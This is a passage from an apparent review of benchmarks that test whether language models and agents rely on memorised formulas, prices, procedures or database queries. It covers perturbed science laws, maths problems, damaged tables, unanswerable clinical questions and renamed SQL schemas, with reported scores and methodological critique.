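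The model's proposals relied heavily on background knowledge. Over 50 rounds, it kept suggesting hypotheses, such as that fungi peak in autumn, without examining the data, and the share of proposals based on the data shrank. The system rejected most of the model's proposals. Those that passed followed the altered patterns, although Zhao and colleagues don't say how many of the five patterns were found.

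The model's proposals are better evidence of recall than the accepted findings are. A model that recalled an autumn pattern in fungi could keep proposing it after the pattern was removed or reversed, and the statistical test would reject it every time. On the original data, the same proposal would pass. DiscoPER found eight of the nine known patterns in the original data (with Claude Sonnet 4.6 according to the main text, or Sonnet 4.5 according to an appendix), but that score doesn't show how many of them the model recalled. This matters only if the aim is to measure discovery, because a recalled idea that passes a fair test is still true of the data.

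The test is also limited because the system accepts only significant effects. It can reject the claim that birds move north in spring, but it can't easily establish that they don't move.

### New laws of physics

Two other benchmarks ask agents to find a formula instead of a general pattern. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs 20 classic scientific laws with altered versions that have, for example, a different exponent or an extra interaction between two inputs. It does the same with 24 sets of relations from papers published between April and September 2026, which the models were less likely to have seen. The agent gets a description of the variables, sometimes with observations, and submits a formula. Under the strict standard, the agent succeeds only if its formula predicts new cases accurately and matches the true formula exactly.

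Given four observations, the nine models recovered between 18.3% (Qwen3.6 Plus) and 66.7% (GPT-6 Astra) of the classic laws. They recovered none of the altered laws across 540 attempts.

The zero could mean that the models kept giving the old law, or that they had too little data to find the new one. A model that already knows the form of a law can confirm it with four observations, but four observations often can't determine an unfamiliar formula. The zero suggests that the models needed prior knowledge to succeed on the classic laws. It doesn't show that this knowledge misled them, because the study's categories of failure don't separate a return to the original law from any other wrong formula.

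Other results from SciGame show that the models did use the evidence. On altered laws from recent papers, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for predicting new cases (from 0 to 1) was 0.09 with no observations, 0.48 with four, and 0.79 when it could choose its own experiments. Under a looser standard that requires accurate predictions but not the exact formula, three models succeeded on 47% to 65% of these laws with eight observations. When the researchers supplied a formula that combined the original and altered laws, so that the agent only had to work out which one applied, GPT-6 Astra got over 95% right after one experiment. It accepted altered laws but had trouble working out their exact form.

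Checking an agent's formula is a much better test than grading its explanation. When GPT-5.6 Terra chose its own experiments on altered versions of recent laws, its explanations scored 0.815 out of 1, but it recovered only 1.4% of the laws and its predictions scored 0.06. The grader was GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what models remembered before testing what they could discover. Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, has 118 problems based on published formulas. For each problem, they built a "parallel world", a simulator that adds new terms to the published formula and noise modelled on real data. For instance, one world adds a term to a law of earthquake shaking so that the ground absorbs more energy with distance. The agent starts with no data and chooses which experiments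 to run.

To measure recall, Huang and colleagues gave each of 14 models only a description of the variables and asked for the published formula five times. They counted a model as knowing the formula if it got it right at least three times. All 14 models knew 11 of the formulas, and none knew 46 of them.

In the parallel worlds, agents recovered at least the published part of the law in 92% of cases when every model knew the formula, and in 61% when none did. But they recovered the complete law, including the new terms, in only 12% to 13% of cases, regardless of how well known the formula was. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models found the published part, but none found the new terms.

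Recall therefore helped agents find the published part of a law but not the complete law. It may even have made the complete law harder to find. Of the agents that found the published part, about one in seven found the complete law when every model knew the published formula, compared with one in five when none did. Agents may stop looking once a familiar formula fits reasonably well, or the new terms may have been harder to detect in those problems. Success varied much more between models than between levels of recall. GPT-6 found 42% of the complete laws, and 39% of those whose published formula no model knew, while GPT-4o-mini found none.

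An agent can also find a good law and then submit a worse one. On problems with real data, Huang and colleagues scored every formula the agents tried. GPT-5.4-mini's best attempt scored an average of 0.14 higher than its final answer on a scale from 0 to 1, while the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. A tester who sees only the final answer may therefore underestimate what the agent learned from the data. But the best-fitting formula isn't always the right one, as on a nuclear physics problem where one model's best fit contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

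### Trading on remembered prices

Recall can make a trading agent look skilled, just as it made GPT-4's forecasts of the NASDAQ index look better than they were. Investors often test a trading strategy on past prices to see how much it would have earned, but a language model may have memorized those prices. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests for this problem in several ways.

One test for leaked outcomes had 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. For example, one question asks for NVIDIA's closing price on 15 March 2022, and an answer must be within 1% of $229.73 for full credit. Without the market data, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 averaged 85% on questions about prices and 90% on questions about trends. Such precise answers about prices are strong evidence of recall.

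To test whether trading agents use such memories, Li and colleagues altered the information given to five agents built on GPT-4o. They removed or changed news events, replaced price histories with averages or random walks, and altered financial indicators. Depending on the agent, from 69% (TradingAgents) to 82% (FinMem) of predictions stayed the same, which they interpret as reliance on memorised patterns.

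This evidence is weaker than it looks because the altered data has no reference answer, so we don't know how many predictions should have changed. An agent that always recommended buying would never change its predictions, even if it remembered nothing. It would help to repeat the test on dates after the model's training cutoff, because an agent that was just as unresponsive on those dates couldn't be relying on remembered outcomes.

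Li and colleagues compared the agents' returns before and after the cutoff, which was October 2023 for GPT-4o. They chose two periods when the market rose by similar amounts, 13.79% in the middle of 2021 and 13.35% in the second half of 2024. The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. We'd expect this if the agents had been trading on remembered prices, but the periods could also differ in many other ways, such as which companies did well. Running a strategy that doesn't use a language model over both periods would show how much of the drop in returns was due to the market.

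The most direct evidence that exposure to past outcomes can inflate a score comes from Li and colleagues, who trained two small models on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 55% to 77% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On data they hadn't been trained on, accuracy fell by 22% and 18% in relative terms.

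## When the familiar method gives the wrong answer

An agent that follows a memorised procedure uses the real values in a file but doesn't check that the method suits them. As the earlier table of predictions showed, it can pass an ordinary value shift as easily as a careful analyst can. To tell the two apart, a tester has to make a change that leaves the task looking the same but makes the usual method fail.

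Suppose a clinic wants the mean weight of five patients in kilograms, but someone has entered patient E's weight in pounds:

| patient | height_m | weight_kg | bmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.60 | 64 | 25.0 |
| B | 1.70 | 72 | 24.9 |
| C | 1.80 | 81 | 25.0 |
| D | 1.75 | 70 | 22.9 |
| E | 1.50 | 110 | 22.2 |

The usual method gives 397 / 5 = 79.4 kg, but one weight is inconsistent with the last column, which lists each patient's body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). Patient E's index is listed as 22.2, but a weight of 110 kg would make it 48.9. An index of 22.2 implies a weight of 22.2 × 1.50² ≈ 50 kg, which is 110 pounds. Correcting the entry to 50 kg gives the reference answer, 337 / 5 = 67.4 kg.

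Routine data cleaning can fail here too. One common rule discards any value that lies outside the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times that half's width. The middle half here runs from 70 to 81, so the rule discards anything above 97.5. This removes the bad entry without showing what was wrong with it, and the remaining four weights have a mean of 71.75 kg. On the repaired table, the rule would also discard E's correct weight of 50 kg.

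The wrong answers are informative because 79.4 points to the default calculation and 71.75 to a generic clean-up.

### Competition problems with a changed condition

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, used this kind of test in mathematics. For each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions, 12 PhD students wrote a simple version that the original method still solves and a hard version that it doesn't. Both versions change as little of the text as possible and have a different answer from the original.

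In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups do, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which reduces the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the other ten, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

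These are the results for five of the 18 models, in percent correct:

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Accuracy was 16.49 points lower on the hard versions than on the simple ones for o1-mini, and 12.90 points lower for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Both models did about as well on the simple versions as on the originals, so rewording the problems didn't cause the drop.

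The models' written solutions are better evidence that they applied old methods. After checking 20 errors by hand, Huang and colleagues estimated that this kind of memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With a sample of 20, an estimate of 40% is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

Models less often made the error of giving the original problem's answer. This accounted for under 10% of errors on the hard versions for all but three models, one of which was o1-mini. Applying an old method to a new problem usually gives a new wrong answer, so a tester who counts only original answers will miss most cases in which a model reused the old method.

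Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model on the simple versions, but the results on the hard versions were mixed. For the large commercial models, it corrected 24% to 40% of the earlier errors but introduced new ones equal to 18% to 40% of the earlier number. Most models had a net improvement of less than 5%. Some of the new errors would have appeared on any second attempt, as Claude's record on the round-table problem suggests, but others probably came from following the supplied solution too closely.

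However, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the hard versions also require more advanced mathematics. Someone who had never seen the originals would find these versions harder too, so the fall in accuracy doesn't measure how much a model relies on old methods.

In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) tried to control for difficulty by sorting test problems into three levels. "Observe" uses the original problem, "Mutate" changes its numbers or adds irrelevant information, and "Imagine" keeps the original text but adds a statement that revises it. An "Imagine" problem might ask how much someone earns by selling the eggs left after breakfast and baking, then add that the baking now takes a different number of eggs. The researchers turn each problem into a short program, change the program and run it to get the new reference answer.

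Most models scored around 95% on the original grade-school word problems. Nearly all lost about 10% when only the numbers changed, and they did worse still at the "imagine" level. To check whether length alone explained the drop, Xu and colleagues compared problems that took the same number of steps to solve. The models still did worse on the changed problems, and they even did worse on three-step "imagine" problems than on seven-step originals.

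The number of steps is only a rough measure of difficulty, since revising an earlier statement may be harder than doing another sum. The format was also unfamiliar. None of the eight worked examples in the prompts were modified, and most models did significantly better when the researchers added modified ones.

### Damaged tables

The RADAR benchmark that Gu and colleagues published in 2025 applies the same idea to tables. Twelve data scientists supplied clean public tables and questions about them, 53 questions on 27 tables in all. Experts then wrote programs that insert one kind of damage at a time:

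| Damage | Example from a table of taxi rides |
|---|---|
| Missing value | The distance of a ride is blank |
| Bad value | A fare is −1.00 |
| Outlier | A short ride costs $10,000 |
| Inconsistent format | One fare has a dollar sign and the others don't |
| Logical contradiction | A ride ends before it starts |

Each program produces a damaged table and a repaired one. If the other cells determine the correct value, as they do for patient E's weight, the repaired table contains that value. Otherwise, the program deletes the row. The standard calculation gives the reference answer on the repaired table, but it must give a wrong answer or none on the damaged one. This requirement makes RADAR a test for memorised procedures, because an agent that runs the standard calculation without checking the data will always fail.

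The damage affects at least one row and at most 10% of them. The full benchmark has 2,980 combinations of question and table, with 5, 10 or 20 columns and between about 2,000 and 16,000 tokens of text. The main results come from 313 of these, with 10 columns and about 8,000 tokens. The prompt described all five kinds of damage and told models to correct bad values where they reasonably could and otherwise discard the row. Here are the scores of five models that could run Python, in percent correct:

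| Model | Clean | Format | Outlier | Bad value | Missing | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 54.7 | 50.9 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 73.6 | 60.4 | 41.5 | 37.7 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.2 | 54.7 | 31.2 | 41.5 | 35.8 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 64.6 | 54.7 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 64.2 | 64.6 | 47.2 | 39.6 | 48.2 |

The paper's headline figure, a 59% drop for o4-mini, covers only contradictions. Across all five kinds of damage, o4-mini averaged about 62%, a drop of 38 points.

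Without Python, many models did badly even on clean tables. GPT-4.1 scored 17.0% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.9%, which leaves little room for damage to the tables to lower the scores. Accuracy without Python also fell almost to zero on the largest tables, but table size made little difference when models had Python.

Gu and colleagues read the transcripts and found that models with Python could run generic routines, such as deleting every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong. Two models' scores fit this. With Python, o4-mini got 67.6% right when the correct repair was to delete rows, but 44.8% when it had to infer the right value from other cells. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 66.7% and 31.4%.

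Without Python, the same two models did about equally well on both kinds of repair (49.0% and 47.6% for o4-mini, 26.5% and 22.9% for DeepSeek-R1), so their gap with Python probably isn't just because working out a value is harder than deleting a row. It looks as if they deleted rows by habit when they could write code, and were right when deletion happened to be correct. But the gap was only 6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 for o3-mini, and the instruction to discard suspect rows may have encouraged the habit.

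### Are damaged tables just harder?

Any solver has more work to do on a damaged table, so a lower score doesn't prove that an agent is following a memorised procedure. Testers can look for the cause of the errors by keeping the question the same and doing parts of the extra work for the agent.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, did this with 154 damaged tables from RADAR. Human reviewers had found the errors that mattered in each table and worked out the repairs from the visible data, so the tasks were possible. The models then answered each question from the damaged table, from a copy with those errors marked, and from a repaired copy. These are the results with Python, in percent correct:

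| Model | Damaged | Errors marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |

All three models could answer almost every question once the table was repaired, so neither the questions nor the arithmetic was too hard for them. Marking the errors raised accuracy by only 8 to 11 points, and those gains could be due to chance. The markers may have made the task somewhat harder, because a program has to remove them before it can use the numbers. But the models seem to have had more difficulty deciding what to do about a bad value than noticing it.

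Another of their experiments supports this. Qwen Plus inspected each table five times, with the rows in a different random order each time, and found every row that mattered in 111 of 141 tables. It still answered the question incorrectly for 54 of those 111 tables when given only general guidance on handling the errors, and for 39 when given detailed instructions for each kind of damage.

Noticing errors wasn't reliable either. Without Python, GPT-5 Mini found all the bad rows in 43.9% of tables when those rows were near the top and 60.6% when they were near the bottom, although row order didn't affect the correct answer. With Python, the difference was about 3 percentage points and could be due to chance.

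These controls show that the damage causes the errors, but they don't distinguish an agent that runs a familiar routine from one that tries to repair the table and does it badly. To help tell them apart, a tester could run the standard calculation and a few common clean-up routines on the damaged table, then count how many of the agent's wrong answers match the results. RADAR already has the programs needed for the standard calculation. In the clinic example, an agent that slips while repairing E's weight has no particular reason to arrive at 79.4 or 71.75. A match still wouldn't show why the agent used that method, since the agent might have noticed the 110 and decided it was real.

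Zhang and colleagues also ran five models with Python on all 313 tables in August and September 2026. Accuracy, including on the clean tables, ranged from 32.6% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 59.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In 2025, o4-mini had averaged about 68% over the same six categories. But none of the five was among the strongest models of 2026, so we can't tell from these results whether the best models had improved.

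Stronger agents still make related mistakes in more realistic work. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests data agents on large business tasks, reports that many failed runs applied sound methods to the wrong record or measured the wrong quantity. One task asks whether discount offers paid off among members and non-members. Members whose card is declined lose their benefits after seven days, but their contracts stay open for weeks, so counting everyone with an open contract as a member is a mistake. Only Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol published the right table.

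In other *Argo-Bench* tasks, agents must decide where to cut $9.6 million from the bonuses a company pays its couriers. Telling the agents what the bonuses were for, and that there was a comparison group, raised the average score from 18.5 to 61.7. Evidently, many of them could do the right analysis once they knew which one the task required.

### Clinical questions that the records can't answer

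A tester can also make the usual method fail by changing the question. Qiao, Jin and colleagues did this in *EHR-RobustGym* (September 2026), using MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records for 365,000 patients. They published 5,486 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair have the same clinical purpose but differ in one necessary condition, and the database, which stays the same, contains an answer to only one of them. For the other, the agent has to return NULL and show from the records why there is no answer.

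One unanswerable question asks for the first dose of insulin that a patient received after their blood potassium first rose above 6.0. The patient received 10 units at 09:00, but their potassium didn't rise above 6.0 until 10:00, and they had no insulin after that. An agent that looks for the first dose without checking the order of events will report 10 units.

Average success across seven models fell from 62.2% on the answerable questions to 37.9% on the unanswerable ones:

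| Model | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 58.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 82.4 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6 | 53.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7 | 5.6 |

This measure depends on whether an agent is willing to abstain and can justify doing so, as well as on whether it has memorised procedures. GPT-4.1 returned NULL on 80.6% of the unanswerable questions, but only 35.3% of those responses had adequate evidence. A model that tends to answer every question would also do badly, even if it had noticed the problem.

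All seven models did worst on questions where the records and values all exist but aren't related in the way the question requires, as in the insulin example. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 43.2% of these questions, compared with 58.3% when a record didn't exist and 65.8% when a value was missing or contradicted the question. This is what we'd expect if agents run a familiar query and trust any plausible result, because the query is more likely to return one when all the records and values exist. But the gap could also arise because comparing several records is harder than finding that one is absent.

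A reminder to check the evidence didn't help much. It left GPT-5.4's success on unanswerable questions almost unchanged, at 55.3%, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 26.3% to 32.3%.

Qiao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of successful runs. Before training, it succeeded on 3.5% of answerable questions and 0.5% of unanswerable ones. After training on 1,000 examples with only answerable questions, 59.6% of its tool calls on unanswerable questions ran successfully, but it handled only 1.1% of those questions correctly. After training only on unanswerable questions, it likewise succeeded on almost no answerable ones. When the 1,000 examples included both kinds, it succeeded on 30.1% of answerable and 29.4% of unanswerable questions. The model could learn to query the database from either kind of example, but it needed both to learn when a question had an answer.

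## Renaming tables and columns in database querying

In text-to-SQL, a model receives a question and a database schema and writes an SQL query. A grader runs that query and a reference query on the same database, and marks the model correct if both return the same rows. This setup suits renaming tests because a program can rename a column and make the same replacement in the reference query. For the largest seasonal gap in `climate`, the reference query is:

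`SELECT city FROM climate ORDER BY ABS(jan_c - jul_c) DESC LIMIT 1`

If the tester renames `jan_c` to `brenk`, the query becomes:

`SELECT city FROM climate ORDER BY ABS(brenk - jul_c) DESC LIMIT 1`

The new query should still return Yakutsk when run on the renamed table, so the tester can check every replacement automatically. But a wrong query can return the right rows by luck, so some testers run each query on many databases.

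Renaming can detect an agent that recalls the old query, because the renamed table has no `jan_c` column and the database returns an error. The failed query is good evidence of recall if it contains an old name that appears nowhere in the input. Renaming can't detect an agent that recalls the answer "Yakutsk".

### Synonyms and abbreviations

Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dr.Spider*, altered the databases of Spider, then the standard text-to-SQL benchmark. Ma and Wang had renamed only columns that the reference query didn't use. Chang and colleagues instead kept only questions whose query used a changed column, and left the wording of the questions alone. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of PICARD, the best model on Spider at the time:

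| Change | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | `country` becomes `nation` | 73.0 | 56.5 |
| Abbreviation | `ranking-points` becomes `rank-pts` | 74.9 | 64.7 |
| Equivalent content | `birthyear` becomes `age` | 88.7 | 43.7 |

The last change replaces values as well as names, and the model may have to write a different calculation to get the same answer. This extra difficulty probably accounts for part of the 45-point fall.

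The synonyms make the task only slightly harder for a person, so the 16.5-point fall shows that PICARD depended heavily on names. It probably didn't depend on recall, though. Earlier studies had found that Spider's questions often repeat the column names, so a model trained on them can learn to match words instead of working out what a question means. In one example, PICARD found the three youngest winners when the column was `winner_name` but not when it was `champ_name`. Matching words would also explain why abbreviations did less harm than synonyms, since `rank-pts` still looks like "ranking points".

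### A steady score as a sign of memory

A year later, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, tested directly for recall by comparing GPT-3.5 on Spider and on databases it couldn't have seen. They wrote ten new databases with 202 questions, called Termite, and distributed them in encrypted form to keep them out of training data. Ten people who knew SQL found the two sets about equally hard, averaging 91% on Spider and 94% on Termite when choosing the right query from three.

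GPT-3.5 received each database as a dump, a text file of commands that rebuild the tables. In one test, the researchers hid a quarter of the column names and removed the data rows. GPT-3.5 restored 33% of the hidden names on Spider and 13% on Termite. A model can guess some hidden names from the visible ones, but GPT-3.5 restored every hidden name on two Spider databases.

The researchers then made the dumps less informative. They deleted the foreign keys, which declare how the tables link to each other, and the sample rows, but kept all the names. These are GPT-3.5's average accuracies in percent, before and after the change:

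| Questions | Spider | Termite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1 → 91.1 | 74.0 → 62.0 |
| Medium | 77.2 → 72.7 | 67.1 → 63.7 |
| Hard | 48.8 → 48.7 | 28.3 → 22.7 |
| Extra hard | 30.9 → 29.0 | 31.1 → 29.0 |

Ranaldi and colleagues interpret the steadier scores on Spider as a sign of memory, whereas testers usually find a steady score reassuring and treat a fall as the warning sign. The right inference depends on whether the change removes information. Renaming a column to a synonym leaves a careful reader everything it needs, so its score should hold. Deleting the foreign keys removes useful information, so a model working only from the dump should do worse. A model that does just as well may have recalled the missing information. Testers should therefore decide in advance whether a change preserves or removes information, or they could take either result as evidence of recall.

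The scores support the conclusion only weakly. They fell less on Spider than on Termite for easy and hard questions, but slightly more for medium ones. The largest fall, 12 points on Termite's easy questions, can't be due to the missing foreign keys, because easy questions use only one table. The missing sample rows may have caused it. It may also be chance, since Termite has only about 50 easy questions and 12 points is about six of them. A model could also infer many of the links between tables without memory, for example when two tables both have a `student_id` column. The hidden-name test is better evidence that GPT-3.5 had learned Spider during training.

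### Splitting, merging and rearranging tables

Real database schemas change in more ways than renaming. In *EvoSchema*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) took questions from BIRD, a benchmark with larger and messier databases than Spider's, and made ten kinds of change to the schemas. They added, removed, renamed, split and merged both columns and tables. They kept each question fixed and rewrote the reference query where necessary. If they removed a column that the query needed, the question no longer had a reference query.

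Changes to tables lowered accuracy significantly more than changes to columns, in tests of models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. Splitting a table often makes the task harder for any solver, so this difference doesn't show that the models remembered table layouts better than column names. For example, after the laboratory table was split into three, a model asked to find patients with a low albumin level also had to work out which of the three contained albumin. Merging the patient and laboratory tables, by contrast, simplifies the query by removing the need to join them. A fall in accuracy after a merge would therefore be better evidence that a model was relying on the old schema.

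Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the same questions with varied schemas. On some kinds of schema change, these models scored up to 33 points higher than models trained only on the original schemas. Models trained on a single schema for each question evidently learned patterns that didn't carry over to changed schemas.

*Same Data, Different Schemas* (Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande, 2026) shows how much a database's layout matters even when the data are invented, so that a model can't have memorised them. The researchers turned one conceptual model of a social media service, a diagram of its accounts, live streams, clips and so on, into ten databases with the same content. One database might keep all accounts in a single table with a column for the type of account, and another might have a separate table for each type. Each AI model received only the commands that create the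 tables, without any rows, and had to write a query in one pass for each of 15 questions. The researchers did the same for an invented shop.

If the models understood the schemas, the queries for one question should return the same result on all ten databases. This is a metamorphic relation like those described earlier. The table shows how often the results matched for a pair of databases, in percent:

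| Model family | Social media | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6 | 88.7 |
| Claude | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT | 43.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek | 33.9 | 47.4 |

The shop questions were clearer and some of the models were newer, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Some mismatches came from how a schema represents absence. When asked how many clips people had made from each live stream, Claude counted the rows of a linking table in one database, which left out streams without clips because they have no rows there. In another database, Claude's query started from the table of streams and gave these streams a count of zero. Either result could be a reasonable answer, so a mismatch doesn't always mean a query was wrong. Other mismatches were mistakes. For a question about creators, one query joined the table of streamers, who are only one kind of creator, and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843.

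The study didn't run each question twice on the same schema, so it didn't measure how often a model's results would differ anyway. At least one mismatch looks like ordinary variation. For a question about subscribers, the relevant tables had the same structure in two of the databases, but DeepSeek wrote a correct query for one and an incorrect query for the other. The real effect of the schemas is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table. But two wrong queries can return the same rows, so some of the matches are between wrong queries.

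When the researchers added the conceptual model and an explanation of the schema's design to the prompt for the shop, overall disagreement fell to about 10%. Much of the disagreement had come from missing information about what the tables represented. In response to this kind of sensitivity, *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) proposes rewriting schemas to make them easier for models to query.

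### What an agent can repair by exploring

A one-pass model has to write the correct query from the schema alone. If it writes `jan_c` when the column has been renamed `brenk`, the query fails. An agent that makes the same mistake gets an error message and can then list the real columns and look at some rows, so it can often work out what a name means as well as how it is spelled.

Looking at the data can also prevent errors unrelated to renaming. In the study of equivalent schemas, some queries filtered for "clip" when the database contained "Clip", so they found nothing. On another question, Gemini's query for the streamers who had hosted the most live streams ranked a blank entry first, with 2,000 streams. An agent that looked at either result would have good reason to try again.

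Exploration helps much less when a wrong query runs and returns a plausible result. An agent that gets a list of 1,480 creators can't tell from the list that another 1,363 are missing. It would have to think of counting the creators separately.

If a one-pass model keeps its score on renamed tables, it can't have been copying old queries. But an agent that keeps its score may have recalled an old query, received an error and corrected it, so a steady score can show that an agent is able to work without its memory, but not that it never uses it.

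*LLM NL2SQL Robustness* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) compared one-pass and agentic systems, using models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. It changed the questions but not the schemas. Typing errors and similar noise hurt the one-pass systems more than the agents, while rewording hurt the agents more. The rewording result fits Zhang and Guo's finding that rewording changed agents' answers more often than formatting did. But the one-pass systems answered 200 questions from Spider and the agents 135 from its much harder successor, Spider 2.0, so the difference may come from the questions rather than the agents' exploration.

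Tu and colleagues also gave the agents access to extra databases unrelated to the question. Accuracy fell, and it fell further when the extra databases had names similar to the correct one's. Agents evidently use names to decide where to look, so a misleading name can send them to the wrong data before they read any values.

### Renaming databases that a model knows

The most complete test of this kind is in *LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, November 2026). In this system, a small model answers the questions it is confident about and passes the rest to an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5. The agent can print the schema with a few sample rows, and its instructions allow up to eight queries per question. Before relying on the benchmark scores, the researchers checked how much of the benchmarks Opus had memorised.

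They first gave Opus only a question and the name of the database, with no schema and no tools, and asked for a query. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of the agent that could use the database:

| Question set | Questions | Correct without schema | Reference query reproduced | Correct with database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Realistic | 508 | 94.7 | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| KaggleDBQA | 185 | 79.5 | 53.0 | 76.2 |
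| BIRD, training part | 348 | 79.3 | 48.3 | 80.2 |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 500 | 86.2 | 58.4 | not tested |

A model could guess a few common column names, but it could reproduce 48% to 92% of the reference queries word for word only if it had seen them. Opus did about as well without the database as with it on all three sets where the two can be compared.

A second probe gave Opus the first half of a question and asked it to write the rest. On the BIRD training questions, Opus reproduced the exact ending for 77 out of 100 when the prompt named the dataset and for 8 when it didn't. For KaggleDBQA, the numbers were 66 and 4. Naming a dataset can therefore strongly cue recall, even before the model is given any of its columns.

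These probes show what Opus could recall, but not whether the agent used it. To find out, Memon and colleagues renamed eight BIRD databases:

1. They had a model from another company, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rename every table and column. A new name couldn't share any word of three or more letters with the old one.
2. A program put the new names into the reference queries. The researchers ran each rewritten query and would have dropped any that no longer returned the original result. All 177 passed.
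3. They reworded the questions and BIRD's accompanying hints, but kept literal values such as names and dates so that the queries would still match the data.
4. They ran the agent on the renamed databases without changing it in any other way.

The agent answered 128 of the 177 questions correctly (72.32%) with the original names and 129 (72.88%) with the new ones. The small model had passed on these questions, so they were probably harder than average. The agent's model could recite much of the benchmark, but if the agent had simply been copying remembered queries, the new names should have caused many failures.

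However, the agent had help from candidate queries in its prompt. The small model wrote these for the original schemas, which were in the training data of its base model, and Memon and colleagues then translated them into the new names along with the reference queries. In an earlier experiment with other BIRD questions, the agent adopted one of the candidates on 279 of the 330 questions that had any. A cleaner test would leave the candidates out or generate them from the renamed schemas. Giving Opus the renamed schema without the query tool would also show how much exploration contributes.

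Memon and colleagues point out that renaming also doesn't stop a model from recalling the structure of a query. A model might remember that a question requires joining two tables, grouping by customer and keeping the top five, and only need to fill in the new names. Changing the values wouldn't expose this either, because the same structure would usually still be right. A tester would have to change the task so that the old structure gives a wrong answer, as in the tests for memorised procedures.

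Errors in BIRD's reference queries provide another way to look for recall. The maintainers corrected some of these queries in 2025, which changed the result on 83 questions in the development set. With access to the database and the candidates, Opus matched the old result on 39 of these questions and the new one on 26, while the small model matched the old result on 15 and the new one on 24. An agent that reads the data has no obvious reason to prefer a faulty reference, so Opus may have been recalling some of the old answers. But with only 83 questions, neither difference is statistically significant.

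The researchers built eight databases from public data dated July 2026 or later, after Opus's training cutoff, on subjects such as earthquakes and the World Cup. Opus answered 97.4% of 227 questions correctly. It can't have memorised the reference queries for these questions, so it can do this work without recall. The score isn't comparable with its 80% on BIRD, though, because the new questions often included the names of the columns or the codes needed to answer them.

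### When the outdated memory is the agent's own

An agent can also rely on something it learned earlier in the same job. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with a database of Amazon product reviews that used obscure names, such as `prc` for price and `vrf` for verified purchases. Agents answered 40 questions in a row and could run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer earned up to one point, with more credit for using fewer queries, and a wrong answer earned zero. This scoring rewards an agent for remembering how the database works.

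After question 20, the researchers changed the database without telling the agent:

- Updated prices for electronics appeared in a new column, `prc_v2`, but the old column stayed.
- The dates of musical instrument reviews moved to separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old timestamps became blank.
- The table of musical instrument attributes lost some rows and got the suffix `_legacy`, and a new table took over its role.
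- Office products got a new column for verified purchases, but only 70% of its rows had a value.

This migration differs from ordinary renaming because some old queries still run. An agent whose notes list `prc` as the price column will get an outdated price and no error message. This is an original-answer error caused by the agent's own notes rather than its training. Switching entirely to the new columns isn't safe either, because the new column for verified purchases is incomplete. The agent has to compare the old and new columns to tell which to use.

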